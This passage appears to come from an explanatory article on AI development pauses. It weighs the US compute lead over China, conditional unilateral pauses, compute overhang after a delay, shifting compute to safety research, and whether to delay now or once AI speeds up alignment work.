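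Some supporters of delay think the lead matters less than this suggests. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that a slowdown in research would not remove this advantage. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how many researchers a country has. Parrack accepts that the argument could weaken if export controls on chips failed or if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not.

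Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute answers the objection differently. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he defends a conditional pause, in which one company stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if nobody else pauses. The company risks losing only part of its lead.

A delay can also make later progress faster. If companies stopped training for three years while their computing power kept growing by 180% a year, they would end up with about 22 times as much computing power. Better algorithms would add to that if research on them continued, and the first model after the delay could be a far bigger jump than any before it. Alignment researchers would by then have studied only much weaker models. A slowdown that lets companies train models in smaller steps avoids some of this problem.

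Slower progress also means that people spend longer with each generation of imperfect models, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In Gan's economic model, a company can instead move computing power from its customers to safety research without changing when new capabilities arrive. If the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 75%, this lowers it to 51%. Also slowing capabilities research lowers it by less than one more percentage point, even under the best such rule tested. These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works. The model also limits how long anyone may delay a capability, so it is of little use for judging delays of many years.

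### Delay now or later?

If companies can delay only briefly, they might do better to save the delay until AI has sped up alignment research. A month of that research produces less than two months of progress at 1.8 times the old pace, but five months at five times the old pace. This supports a plan to build very capable AI as early as possible and then use the lead over competitors to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejects the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks it is in practice the same as an open race, because both rest on the belief that the good companies must get there first.

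Saving the delay for later does not help legislatures, because a month's delay gives them one month whenever it comes, and they may need it before the most dangerous systems exist. The lead may also be too short to use. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. In the two-line model, alignment still needs 15 years of work at today's pace when dangerous AI arrives. To finish in a month, researchers would have to work 180 times as fast as they do today, and AI would have to be able to speed up every part of the work.
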